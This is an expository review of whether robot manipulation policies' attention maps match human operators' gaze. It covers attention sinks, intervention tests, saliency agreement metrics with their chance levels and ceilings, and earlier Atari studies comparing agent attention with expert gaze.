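Robotics papers still use attention maps to draw conclusions about what a policy depends on. *WorldGuide* (2026) says that its maps, in which wall tiles and countertops stay dark, demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". The maps alone can't establish that. Testing it would require putting distractors on the countertop and counting how often the robot fails.

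### Why a bright patch may mean little

Jain and Wallace mostly studied networks with a single layer of attention, whereas a VLA has dozens. The vector for an image patch starts out describing only that patch, but every layer adds information from other positions. In later layers, the vector at the cup's position may also contain information about the plate, and the vector for a piece of bare table may contain information about both. An attention weight in a late layer therefore shows which position the policy reads from, but not which part of the scene the information originally came from.

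In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed five vision-language models pictures of three objects in a line. In the simplest version, the objects were coloured squares, and the models had to name the colour of the square next to a given one. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict a square's place in the line from the vectors of its patches. These classifiers also worked on the empty background, where each object's place could be read from a whole strip of patches around it.

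That information could have been present without the models using it, so the team exchanged vectors between pairs of pictures, changing the information about order but not the colours. Exchanging only the vectors of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but exchanging them together with the vectors of their background strips did. When the team removed the order from the image vectors, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. The language part of the model could partly rebuild the order in its middle layers, this time at the positions of the objects.

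These models answered questions rather than controlling robots, but VLAs build on models of the same general type. If a VLA stores the layout of a table in the same way, it could locate the plate by attending to the bare table beside it. Someone looking at the attention map could then mistake the bright patch there for a shortcut.

Attention weights also leave out each token's value, the vector that it passes on. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, so a large weight on a very small value contributes little. Zheng and colleagues found an extreme case in π0.5's start token, which marks the beginning of the text and contains nothing about the scene. The table shows the second of the 18 layers. The last column is the product of the first two and is only a rough guide, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out.

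| Tokens | Share of attention | Typical length of value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.780 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Language | 0.112 | 6.19 | 0.69 |
| Image | 0.012 | 12.50 | 0.15 |

The start token receives 65 times as much attention as the image. When the value vectors are included, the ratio falls to about four to one, and the language tokens contribute the most.

Jiang and colleagues do this calculation properly, using a method Kobayashi and colleagues introduced for language models in 2020. For each pair of an action token and a source token, they multiply the attention weight by the value vector after the layer's output matrix has transformed it, add the results over all heads and layers, and take the length of the sum. In π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26 to 28 per cent of the total on LIBERO, but only about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed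 tasks.

Even this measure doesn't show what a contribution does. When Zheng and colleagues set the start token's value to zero, the predicted actions changed substantially. When they replaced it with the start token's value from a different scene, the actions barely changed. The token evidently shifts the movements in nearly the same way whatever the cameras show. The policy succeeded in 140 of 250 trials without it and 107 with it, although the gain was smaller in a second run.

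Zheng and colleagues also replaced the values of the first and last action tokens, whose contributions are about one and a half times as large as the average action token's. Success fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. The same change to two tokens near the start of the chunk lowered it by 25 to 28 points. This difference may be partly because the robot carries out only the first five actions before it plans again, so it never performs the last one. They conclude that "a token's role has to be tested by intervention".

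An attention sink is a token that receives much attention but contributes little. Attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so networks tend to learn a token to put the excess on. If that token is an image patch, it shows up in the heatmap.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, examined the attention of their policy, based on π0.5, to find out why it failed at some tasks. The same few image patches received high attention in all three cameras in every frame, whatever the robot was doing. The top 12 of the 768 patches received 31.9 per cent of all attention on the images, compared with the 1.6 per cent they would receive if attention were spread equally. The cause was the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each patch's location. A few patches had extremely long ones, including one 14 times the average length.

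The team added extra tokens, called registers, to serve as sinks, but the network kept using the old cells. They then copied the unusual position embeddings into the registers and replaced the originals with averages of their neighbours. After this change, the maps followed the grippers and objects, such as a bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for. The team did not test the change separately and has no evidence that it made the policy more successful. A heatmap can evidently go from useless to readable without any known improvement in behaviour. Before the repair, nearly a third of the attention on the images would have lowered any agreement with human gaze, whatever the policy had learned about the task.

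Gradient maps have this problem too. Agrawal and colleagues' maps highlight corners of the image that show nothing relevant to the task. They argue that the network stores information about the whole scene there and that the corners do matter. The work by Cui and colleagues makes this plausible. Masking only the corners would test it directly.

### Where two policies attend, and what they need

*VLA-Trace*, by Shi and colleagues, is the most extensive attempt to connect attention with behaviour. It mainly compares π0.5 with OpenVLA, an older VLA that generates its actions one token at a time, like a language model. Shi and colleagues first measured where the action tokens' attention fell during LIBERO-10, ten simulated tasks that mostly have two steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. The simulator records which pixels belong to the robot and to each object, so attention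 can be compared with their exact outlines.

In the overlap scores below, a patch counts as bright if it is among the brightest tenth. Each score is the number of bright patches inside the outline divided by the number of patches that are bright, inside the outline, or both.

| Measure, over the whole task | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on robot and objects | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Overlap with objects | 0.14 | 0.15 |
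| Overlap with robot and objects | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Brightest patch is on robot or objects | 63% | 96% |

Shi and colleagues infer from the higher overlap with the robot and objects together that the policies attend to the whole area where the two interact. They may be right, but even a random map would overlap more with a larger outline. Similarly, a share of 0.63 is impressive if the robot and objects fill a tenth of the image, but not if they fill half of it.

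The brightest patch in OpenVLA's attention map was almost always on the robot or a relevant object, while π0.5's was elsewhere more than a third of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to π0.5 spreading its attention more broadly. Attention sinks like those Larchenko and colleagues found in a policy based on π0.5 could also be responsible.

In the stove task, π0.5 also attended more to the stove in the first half and more to the moka pot in the second, similar to how people's gaze follows the steps of a task. The halves only roughly match the task's two steps, because Shi and colleagues split each run at its midpoint rather than when the stove came on. In both models, the shares of attention for the whole run are higher than those for either half, so the figures can't all be simple averages over the same outlines.

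Shi and colleagues then used attention knockout, which cuts connections between tokens to find out which ones the policies need. They add minus infinity to the chosen scores before the softmax, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero and divides the attention among the remaining tokens. They can do this while the model combines the images with the text, or afterwards, while the action tokens read from the result. The table gives the average success rate on four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 200 trials per set.

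| Connection cut in all layers | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Actions to image patches | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Actions to all text tokens | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Image and text, before any action | 40.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5's performance fell by just 1.3 percentage points when only the path from the instruction to the action tokens was blocked, but by 57 points when image and text could not exchange information beforehand. The most likely explanation is that the image patches normally take in information from the instruction before the action tokens attend to them. *VLA Knows Its Limits* reaches the same conclusion from the attention weights. An image patch of a cup that receives high attention may therefore carry information from the word "cup" as well as the cup's appearance.

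In OpenVLA the mixing probably goes the other way, from image to text. Its text comes after the image in the input, so the text tokens can absorb what the image shows, and cutting the actions off from the text also removes much of the image information. When the actions were cut off from the image patches instead, OpenVLA still succeeded in 44 per cent of trials on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 75.5 per cent normally. A heatmap of attention from actions to patches does not show this indirect route, even though OpenVLA's heatmaps look better focused than the other model's.

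When a policy fails after an attention knockout, the cause may be unfamiliar text vectors as well as missing information. On LIBERO-10, π0.5's success fell from 93.5 per cent to zero when Shi and colleagues stopped image and text from exchanging information, but went back up to 71.5 per cent when they also hid the text from the action tokens. Hiding more information can't have taught the policy the task, so the first knockout probably left the text vectors in a state unlike any in training, and using them did more harm than good. Shi and colleagues limit their claim to what the policy needs under this particular intervention.

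The 71.5 per cent is surprising because the instruction should not have been able to affect the actions. The policy must have used the scene to identify most of the tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share the same scene, it scored only 10.5 per cent.

On LIBERO-10, blocking attention from π0.5's actions to the images in just one layer could reduce success to 4 per cent. A heatmap averaged over 18 layers gives that layer about a twentieth of the weight, so it could look quite different from the attention that matters most. OpenVLA had several layers that were vulnerable to this kind of knockout.

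Shi and colleagues hid parts of the camera images while the policies worked. Filling in the target objects with the background colour lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 percentage points and OpenVLA's by 48. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 69 points, to almost zero. Blacking out the background lowered the two models' success rates by 25 and 30 points, but reducing it to a coarse mosaic lowered them by only 8 and 3. Both models seem to use the rough layout of the scene, which people can take in with peripheral vision.

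π0.5 depended much more on the gripper than on the rest of the robot arm. Hiding the gripper in the background colour lowered performance by 53 points, while hiding the rest of the arm lowered it by only 7. People seldom look at their own empty hand as they reach for something, so a π0.5 heatmap with a bright gripper would differ from human gaze while correctly marking something the policy depends on.

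## How is agreement scored, and what would chance look like?

If a policy's attention map gives weight to a gripper that the operator never looks at, some agreement scores drop sharply and others barely change. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it is calculated and what a map made without any information about the scene would score.

Most of the scores come from research on programs that predict where people will look in a photograph. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues analysed eight of these scores in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016). A small example shows how the main scores differ.

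### Four patches and two policies

Suppose an image has only four patches, showing a cup, a plate, the table and the wall. The operator's gaze map is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Policy A's attention is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so it puts 40 per cent of its weight on the table and wall. Policy B's attention is (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), so it puts only 1 per cent on the plate.

Correlation measures how closely two maps rise and fall together. To compute it, we subtract the average, 0.25, from every value, multiply the two maps' remainders patch by patch, and add up the products. We then divide that sum by the square root of each map's summed squared remainders. The result lies between −1 and 1. Here it is 0.90 for both policies, because B's remainders are exactly 4.8 times A's, and multiplying all of a map's remainders by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A bright patch that nobody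 looked at lowers the score as much as a dark patch that somebody looked at.

Top-k overlap is the amount of gaze inside the k patches that receive the most attention. Pani and Yang use it with k = 10 for robot policies. With k = 1, both policies score 0.7, because both rank the cup first. Attention outside the top k doesn't affect the score, so an unneeded patch lowers it only by displacing a patch with more gaze from the top k.

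KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical maps and has no upper limit. From gaze G to attention S, the formula is

KL = Σ G ln(G / S)

where the sum runs over all patches. Patches without gaze add nothing. Policy A's score is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.51. For policy B the two terms are −0.23 and 1.02, which gives 0.79. B does worse because it neglects the second patch that the operator looked at.

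The last two scores use the operator's individual fixations, say seven on the cup and three on the plate, instead of a gaze map. Normalized scanpath saliency, or NSS, rescales the attention map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averages its values at the fixations. NSS behaves much like correlation and penalises both kinds of error. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the map ranks a fixated patch above one without fixations, with ties counting half. Only the order of the patches matters, so a little attention spread over the background barely lowers the score.

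| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Equal attention everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 | undefined |
| Top-1 overlap | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 on average |
| NSS | 1.04 | 1.04 | undefined |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| KL (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Policy B has a slightly worse KL score than a map that gives all four patches equal weight. The other scores don't distinguish it from policy A.

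The ranking of real models also depends on the score. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compared saliency maps from four commercial models with people's average gaze on 33 images. GPT-4o had the best KL, 1.77. Gemini Pro located the gaze well, but its KL was 2.75 because it distributed the intensity differently.

### Why a missed patch should cost more than an extra one

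In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the saliency maps of programs that play Atari games with the gaze of expert players. They argue that whatever a player looks at is important, but that other things may be too, because the player can attend to them without looking at them or hold them in memory. They therefore report Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence alongside correlation.

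The studies of people handling objects largely support this argument, although many of the tea-makers' fixations had no clear function.

KL still penalises extra attention somewhat, because attention on the wall leaves less for the cup and plate. It is exactly the sum of two parts: −ln of the share of attention that falls on patches with gaze, and a term that depends on how the policy divides that share among them. The first part accounts for nearly all of A's 0.51, and the second for nearly all of B's 0.79. The penalty for extra attention is the same wherever it falls and rises slowly, to 0.69 if half the attention is elsewhere and 2.3 if 90 per cent is. The penalty for missing a patch with gaze rises more steeply, and grows without limit as the attention there approaches zero.

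The direction in which KL is calculated also matters. Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, trained models that describe first-person video, and used KL from attention to gaze instead. This direction requires some gaze in every patch that gets attention, so suppose the operator's map is blurred to (0.69, 0.29, 0.01, 0.01). KL from attention to gaze is then 0.91 for A and 0.30 for B, but KL from gaze to attention is 0.42 for A and 0.74 for B, so the two directions rank the policies in opposite orders.

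KL is also very sensitive to zeros. Bylinskii and colleagues erased a random quarter of the brighter pixels from people's gaze maps and compared the results with the originals. Correlation fell only from 1 to 0.85, but KL rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 of a chance map. Softmax attention weights never reach exactly zero, but processed heatmaps often do, for example when a researcher subtracts an average map and discards the negative values. Software then adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the size of that constant can largely determine the result. If a policy gave the cup all its attention and the plate none, its KL would be 10.2 with the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues use and 3.5 with a constant of one millionth.

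Scores based only on rank have the opposite weakness, because vague maps can do very well. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of four captioning networks with the gaze of 49 students who looked at 200 photographs and described them. The students' gaze was about as concentrated as if it had covered 18 to 26 of 196 patches equally. The networks that used an LSTM, an older type of text generator, spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 patches. Yet by rank correlation they reached 81 to 89 per cent of the agreement between people, compared with 47 to 74 per cent for the transformers, whose attention was sharper. Tiny differences in attention were enough to put the patches in roughly the right order. A policy's rank-based score is therefore hard to judge unless the researcher also reports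 how concentrated its attention is.

### What a map with no skill would score

On a grid of 256 patches, ten patches picked at random contain 10/256, or 3.9 per cent, of the gaze on average. This average is the same however the gaze is distributed, although single frames vary widely. The chance level for KL does depend on the distribution. Equal attention to all 256 patches gives a KL of 5.5 if the gaze is on one patch and 3.2 if it covers ten patches evenly.

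This makes raw KL values from different studies nearly impossible to compare. Guo and colleagues' model of human gaze predicted Atari players' fixations with a KL of 1.41 and an AUC of 0.97. In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, a blob in the middle of the image had a better KL of 1.24, but a much worse AUC of 0.78.

The blob does this well because people tend to look near the centre of a picture and photographers tend to put their subject there. The table shows averages for 300 photographs that 39 people viewed freely for two seconds each.

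| Map | Correlation | NSS | AUC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| Gaze map from a different photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 6.12 |
| Centre-weighted map | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Gaze of one other viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 6.19 |
| Estimated limit with unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

A centre-weighted map that ignores the image scores almost as high on AUC as another person's gaze. One remedy is shuffled AUC, which compares the fixated places with places that people fixated in other images. The centre-weighted map's score then drops to 0.51, about chance.

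A task weakens this centre bias but doesn't remove it. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that people's fixations were somewhat further from the centre when searching than when viewing freely, but clearly centred in both cases. But a centre-weighted map does poorly on video from head-mounted cameras. *In the Eye of Transformer* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the gaze predictor that Pani and Yang later used to produce their synthetic gaze. It scored the predictor by F1, which combines the share of the marked area that is correct with the share of the true gaze area that is marked. On videos of people preparing meals, the predictor scored 44.8 and a centre-weighted map scored 10.7.

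A robot's cameras could fall anywhere between these cases. A wrist camera points at whatever the gripper is approaching, so a blob at the center of its image may match the operator's gaze fairly well. The fairest baseline is probably the average gaze map for the same camera from other demonstrations.

An untrained copy of the network is another useful baseline. Guo and colleagues found that untrained networks already had a correlation of 0.17 with predicted human gaze, because they responded to conspicuous shapes. Training raised the correlation to 0.32, so more than half of the final figure did not come from learning the game.

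### How high a score can go

Even a perfect model of people in general can't predict one person's gaze exactly. In *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection*, Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011) used data from 48 viewers to measure the range of scores available to such models. They set the lower limit by predicting one person's fixations from other people's fixations on other pictures, and the upper limit by using other people's fixations on the same picture. The AUC limits were 0.729 and 0.802 for natural scenes, and 0.673 and 0.846 for urban ones. The range for natural scenes was only 0.073 wide, so an AUC of 0.78 would be 70 per cent of the way from the lower limit to the upper.

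About 20 viewers were enough for a stable upper limit, though a model that also used an individual's viewing habits could exceed it. With only one other viewer, the estimate is poor, especially for KL, because a single person doesn't look at most of the picture. This explains the 6.19 in the table. *DeepGaze III* deals with the unviewed areas by mixing the other viewers' fixations with a centre-weighted map and a small uniform component.

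Agreement between people can be low. The average rank correlation between two of Christian and colleagues' participants was 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other, so a model scoring 0.20 there would be fairly close to human agreement, though far from a perfect score of one. The choice of ceiling also affects how large an improvement looks. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) divides a model's gain in correlation by the distance that remained to a perfect score. By that rule, a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 closes 11 per cent of the gap. If the realistic ceiling is 0.27, the same rise closes 59 per cent.

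In *GazeAct*, one operator controls the robot in each demonstration, so no frame has gaze from two people performing the task. Researchers could show the recordings to others, but people who watch don't look in quite the same places as people who act. Comparing different operators at matching stages, such as when the gripper closes, would avoid this problem but could give only a rough ceiling on agreement.

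Blur in the gaze map also limits top-k overlap. Suppose each fixation becomes a round spot centred on a patch, with a standard deviation of one patch. The ten brightest patches then contain 77 per cent of the gaze from one fixation. If the gaze divides equally between two distant spots, say one on a cup and one on a plate, the ten brightest patches contain 52 per cent. Even a policy whose attention copied that gaze map perfectly would therefore have a top-10 overlap of only 52 per cent.

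### Two different top-10 overlaps

*Gaze-VLM* also reports a top-10 overlap, which is the proportion of the model's ten most attended patches that lie within the human gaze distribution. The overlap was 42 per cent for a model trained without gaze and 68 per cent for one trained with it. The gaze came from the people wearing the cameras. This score counts patches, whereas the score Pani and Yang later used for robots adds up gaze.

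Counting the patches that match and adding up the gaze they hold can give very different scores. Suppose one patch holds 91 per cent of the gaze, nine others hold 1 per cent each, and a model picks ten patches. If it picks those nine and one empty patch, it scores 90 per cent by counting patches and 9 per cent by adding up gaze. If it picks the main patch and nine empty ones, it scores 10 per cent by counting patches and 91 per cent by adding up gaze.

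The two measures also have different chance levels. For the patch count, chance equals the share of the image that lies within the gaze distribution, so a wider blur or a looser cut-off raises it. If the gaze region covered a quarter of the image, random patches would score 25 per cent on the patch count but 3.9 per cent on gaze mass. The 42 per cent in *Gaze-VLM* therefore cannot be used to judge a robot policy's top-10 overlap.

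Shi and colleagues use a third kind of score, the overlap between bright patches and object outlines. It divides the number of patches the two sets share by the number in either set. If the objects filled a tenth of the image, a random tenth of the patches would score about 0.05. Their two policies scored 0.14 to 0.15. Pani and Yang used the same formula to compare their synthetic gaze with the recorded gaze of people watching simulation videos. The overlap was 68.6 per cent for the top 32 patches, which means about 26 in common, and 82.3 per cent for the top 64. Random choices would give about 7 and 14 per cent, so the synthetic gaze predicted where people look far better than chance, at least for spectators.

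### Matching gaze to the right moment

In *GazeAct*, a shared hardware trigger starts and stops the gaze and robot recordings, and the software matches each gaze sample to the camera image closest in time. But the eyes lead the hands by about half a second, so gaze recorded at the same time as an image may belong to the next step of the task.

Suppose the gripper is closing on the cup while the operator already looks at the plate, and the policy gives the cup 0.6 of its attention and the plate 0.4. Compared with gaze at that instant, the policy's attention has a KL of 0.92 and a top-1 overlap of zero. If the researcher instead averages gaze over a longer period in which the operator looks at the cup and plate equally, the KL falls to 0.02 and the overlap rises to 0.5, even though the policy's attention has not changed.

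Pani and Yang average over a window centered on the current frame, which gets the most weight. *Gaze-VLM* uses a window that covers only the preceding 200 milliseconds or so. It shifts earlier gaze points along with the scene using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image has moved, and drops points that are now hidden. Using earlier gaze points partly makes up for the eyes' lead, but 200 milliseconds is less than half of that lead.

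No single delay suits every action, so reporting the score for a range of delays would be more informative. Gaze from a random moment in the same demonstration would also make a strict baseline. If a policy's attention matched that gaze as well as it matched gaze from the corresponding moment, it would be marking the objects in the scene without following the steps of the task.

### Matching gaze to the right camera

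*GazeAct* operators could not see two of the camera views, so Pani and colleagues transferred gaze points to those views from the one on the screen. The gaze maps for the two unseen views are only as accurate as this transfer. Errors in depth or in the wrist cameras' positions can shift a transferred point, so a program called LightGlue corrects it by matching visual details nearby.

To check the method, an annotator marked the right location by hand in 300 pairs of images. Geometry alone was off by 2.57 patches on average, and the corrected version by 1.36. On a grid 16 patches wide, 1.36 patches is about 8 per cent of the image's width, so a transferred point will often land in a neighbouring patch. Blurring the gaze map reduces the effect of such errors. Without blurring, most scores treat a miss by one patch like a miss by ten. Earth mover's distance, another of the eight scores that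 Bylinskii and colleagues analysed, is an exception because it measures how far weight would have to move to turn one map into the other.

The transfer fails for about a quarter of the targets in the wrist views, for example because something blocks the view or the two images overlap too little. *GazeAct* then uses the centre of the image instead. A policy that always attended to the centre of its wrist images would match these substitutes very well, even though no operator had looked there. The safest way to measure agreement is to use only the view that was on the operator's screen, or at least to report that view separately and leave the substitutes out.

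## Do robot policies attend where people look?

Only one published figure seems to measure this directly for manipulation. Pani and Yang trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on ordinary robot data and found that the ten image patches receiving the most attention contained, on average, 19 per cent of the gaze. The figure was 51 per cent for a version they trained with gaze regularization, a penalty that pulls the policy's attention towards a gaze map.

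Ten random patches would contain 3.9 per cent, so the ordinary policy did about five times better than chance. Even an exact copy of the gaze map would score well below 100 per cent. If the maps are about as blurred as in the earlier example, it would score 77 per cent when the gaze is on one spot and 52 per cent when it is divided between two. The ordinary policy would then have reached between a quarter and a little over a third of the highest possible score. A map that favours the middle of each image might have done as well, but Pani and Yang give no score for one.

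### What lies behind the 19 per cent

The gaze in both figures was synthetic, predicted by a model that receives a short video clip but not the instruction. The model therefore has to infer the task from the robot's movements. In two LIBERO tasks with similar scenes, the robot must put alphabet soup into a basket in one and BBQ sauce in the other. The predicted gaze differed between the two, which Pani and Yang attribute to the sequence of frames. But a person who knew the instruction could look at the right item before the gripper moved towards it, when the video gives little hint of the target. Averaging the gaze maps over later frames only partly solves this.

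To check the predictions, Pani and Yang told people what each task was and used an eye tracker to record their gaze while they watched videos of the simulated robot. The predicted gaze matched the recorded gaze far better than chance, with an overlap of 68.6 per cent for the top 32 patches, but these people were watching the robot, not operating it. Pani and Yang also used gaze recorded in this way to fine-tune the predictor. If they used any of the same recordings for both fine-tuning and checking, the check would overstate how well the predictor does on new videos.

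The ordinary policy's 19 per cent is more informative than the second policy's 51 per cent, because the ordinary policy had never received any gaze data. The team trained the second policy to match synthetic gaze and then scored it against synthetic gaze, so the rise mainly shows that the penalty worked.

Even so, the 19 per cent may understate how closely the ordinary policy's attention matches human gaze. It measures attention from the instruction to the image in the last layer of the vision-language part, not attention from the actions. The query for this attention comes from a learned projection that condenses all the instruction's tokens into one vector. If only the gaze penalty trains that projection, the ordinary policy, which is trained without the penalty, produces its attention map with an untrained projection.

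Attention sinks could also lower the score. One of Pani and Yang's pictures shows the ordinary policy with diffuse attention and a single sharp point largely irrelevant to the task, which is what a sink looks like. A top-10 score is especially sensitive to sinks because a few can fill most of the ten places, even if the policy distributes the rest of its attention sensibly.

### Recorded gaze without a score

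As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a score for how well an ordinary manipulation policy's attention agrees with the recorded gaze of people doing the task. The data needed to compute one exist. Pani and colleagues recorded 20 operators for *GazeAct*, each of whom demonstrated each of 40 tasks 15 times, for 12,000 demonstrations in all. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) released 1,200 demonstrations of six two-armed tasks in *Gaze Prompts*, with gaze recorded by an eye tracker inside the operator's virtual-reality headset.

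Both teams used the gaze mainly to train policies. They describe the ordinary policy's attention but don't score it against the operators' gaze. Pani and colleagues show heatmaps for opening a rice cooker and putting a syringe on a tray. They describe the ordinary policy's attention as often diffuse or partly on the background, while the policy trained with gaze attended more to the cooker's button and the syringe.

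Zhou and colleagues measured whether a policy's attention moves when the task changes. They kept a scene of red and yellow bowls unchanged and switched the instruction from stacking the red bowls to stacking the yellow ones. A person's gaze would largely move from one set of bowls to the other. The team compared the policy's attention maps under the two instructions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of each map's KL divergence from the mean of the two maps. It is zero for identical maps and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

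| Version of π0 | Divergence between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.047 |
| Trained with a gaze penalty | 0.068 |
| Trained with a crosshair at the gaze point | 0.117 |

The ordinary policy spread its attention over the whole tabletop and barely shifted it when the instruction changed. It succeeded in 40 per cent of trials with one instruction and 36 per cent with the other, about as well as a policy would do if it ignored the colour, picked a set of bowls at random and stacked them correctly three quarters of the time. The last row needs some caution because that policy receives a crosshair wherever a separate network predicts a person would look. The crosshair probably moved with the instruction, so the two images were probably not quite the same.

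Most descriptions of ordinary policies as unfocused come from papers that propose a remedy, and their authors choose which heatmaps to print. *ActGaze* attributes poor precision to attention on irrelevant regions and offers a training method to correct it. *Robo-EMG* (2026) compares an ordinary policy, which attends to a whole drawer and the surfaces around it, with a more focused policy trained with recordings of the operators' muscle activity. Shi and colleagues, who set out to diagnose policies rather than improve them, found that 63 per cent of π0.5's attention fell on the robot and the relevant objects. This is evidence against attention being scattered across the scene, although its strength depends on how much of the image the robot and objects filled.

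### People and programs playing Atari

The closest thing to a systematic study predates VLAs and doesn't involve handling objects. Guo and colleagues compared the attention of people and programs playing six Atari games. The programs, called agents, learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error based on the game's rewards, whereas most robot policies learn by copying people.

The human gaze came from experts who played a version of the games that advanced almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look properly. They scored about 35 times as high as the human players in earlier papers on such agents. The agents made many more mistakes than the experts and rarely reached the same situations, so the team trained a network on the experts' gaze and used it to predict where an expert would look in frames from the agents' games. On recordings held back from training, its predictions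 had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze. These predictions are also synthetic gaze, but the network learned from people who were playing rather than watching.

To map the agents' attention, the team blurred a small area of the image around every fifth pixel and measured how much the values in the network's last internal layer changed. A bright spot on the map marks a place where losing detail affects the network, whereas a high attention weight doesn't guarantee such an effect. However, a change in that layer may not change the agent's next action.

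The attention maps of five copies of the same agent, trained from different random starting points, correlated with one another at 0.92. Training raised their correlation with predicted human gaze, but only from 0.17 to 0.32. In Breakout, for example, the agents gradually came to attend to both the ball and the paddle, as people do.

Guo and colleagues then asked whether agents play better as their attention becomes more humanlike. They saved each agent at ten points in its training and correlated its score with how closely its attention map matched human gaze. For comparison, they did the same with a map of what was moving and a map of conspicuous colours, edges and brightness. The table leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored.

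| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Conspicuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.26 |

The study's best-known result is an average correlation of 0.81 for human gaze. Human gaze has the highest correlation in every game, but motion comes close in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, and conspicuous features come close in Frostbite. Human gaze is far ahead of both only in Seaquest. Also, any two things that rise steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

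Comparing different finished agents avoids that problem. The team did this with six other learning methods, including two that work by simulated evolution, and found an average correlation of 0.63 between an agent's score and its attention map's similarity to human gaze. In these games, better players seem to have more human-like maps, but this doesn't show that making an agent's attention more human-like would make it play better.

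### Why a good player may attend to something people ignore

An agent's similarity to people also depended on how far ahead it planned. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor sets how much future rewards count. With a factor of 0.9, each further step reduces a reward's value by a tenth. At 60 frames a second, a reward one second away keeps 0.2 per cent of its value with a factor of 0.9, 55 per cent with the usual 0.99, and 99 per cent with 0.9999.

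Across the games, the agents' attention was most human-like at a discount factor of 0.9. In Breakout, agents with this setting attended mainly to the ball, those with 0.9999 to the number of lives left, and those with 0.99 to both. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the more far-sighted agents attended to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen, while people watched an approaching enemy. The short-sighted agents scored 15 per cent higher than the usual ones in Seaquest and 18 per cent higher in Ms. Pac-Man.

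The oxygen bar matters because the submarine is lost when the oxygen runs out. Guo and colleagues suggest that people keep such things in memory and check them only now and then, so a gaze map hardly shows them. A robot policy that predicts each action from the current images alone can't remember what it saw earlier. If it needs to know whether a drawer is still open, it may have to attend to the drawer throughout the task, even though a person would glance at it once.

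### Attention just before a failure

When an agent fails, it may have missed something important, or it may have seen it and still made a bad move. Guo and colleagues used human gaze to try to distinguish these two kinds of failure. In each game except Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly, the researchers compared 100 frames from just before an agent lost a life with 100 ordinary frames.

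In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention was less human-like before a failure than at other times. In one frame, the agent attended to the foot of a ladder, while the predicted human gaze was on the player's character and a nearby enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, attention was more human-like before a failure. One Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost that was about to catch it and still ran into it. In Breakout, the agent sometimes ignored the ball and sometimes attended to it but still missed it.

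The team interprets a drop in similarity as a problem of perception and a rise as a problem of decision-making. That is plausible for the individual frames, but the averages are harder to interpret. When a ghost is right next to the player, only the ghost is worth attending to, so any two maps may agree better. Experts seldom get into such trouble, so the gaze predictor probably had few examples of it to learn from. The predictor's accuracy also varied by game, from a correlation with real gaze of 0.45 for Montezuma's Revenge to 0.67 for Ms. Pac-Man. Nobody tested whether changing what the agents attended to would let them survive.

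The team also tested the agents on frames from late stages of the experts' games, which the agents had never reached. Similarity to human gaze fell sharply in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear. In one frame, people looked at an unfamiliar fire beacon while the agent attended to a familiar skull. Similarity rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the same objects just get faster and more numerous. These results are the study's clearest hint that a mismatch can reveal a gap in what a network has learned. The test would be easy to repeat with a robot by putting new objects on the table.

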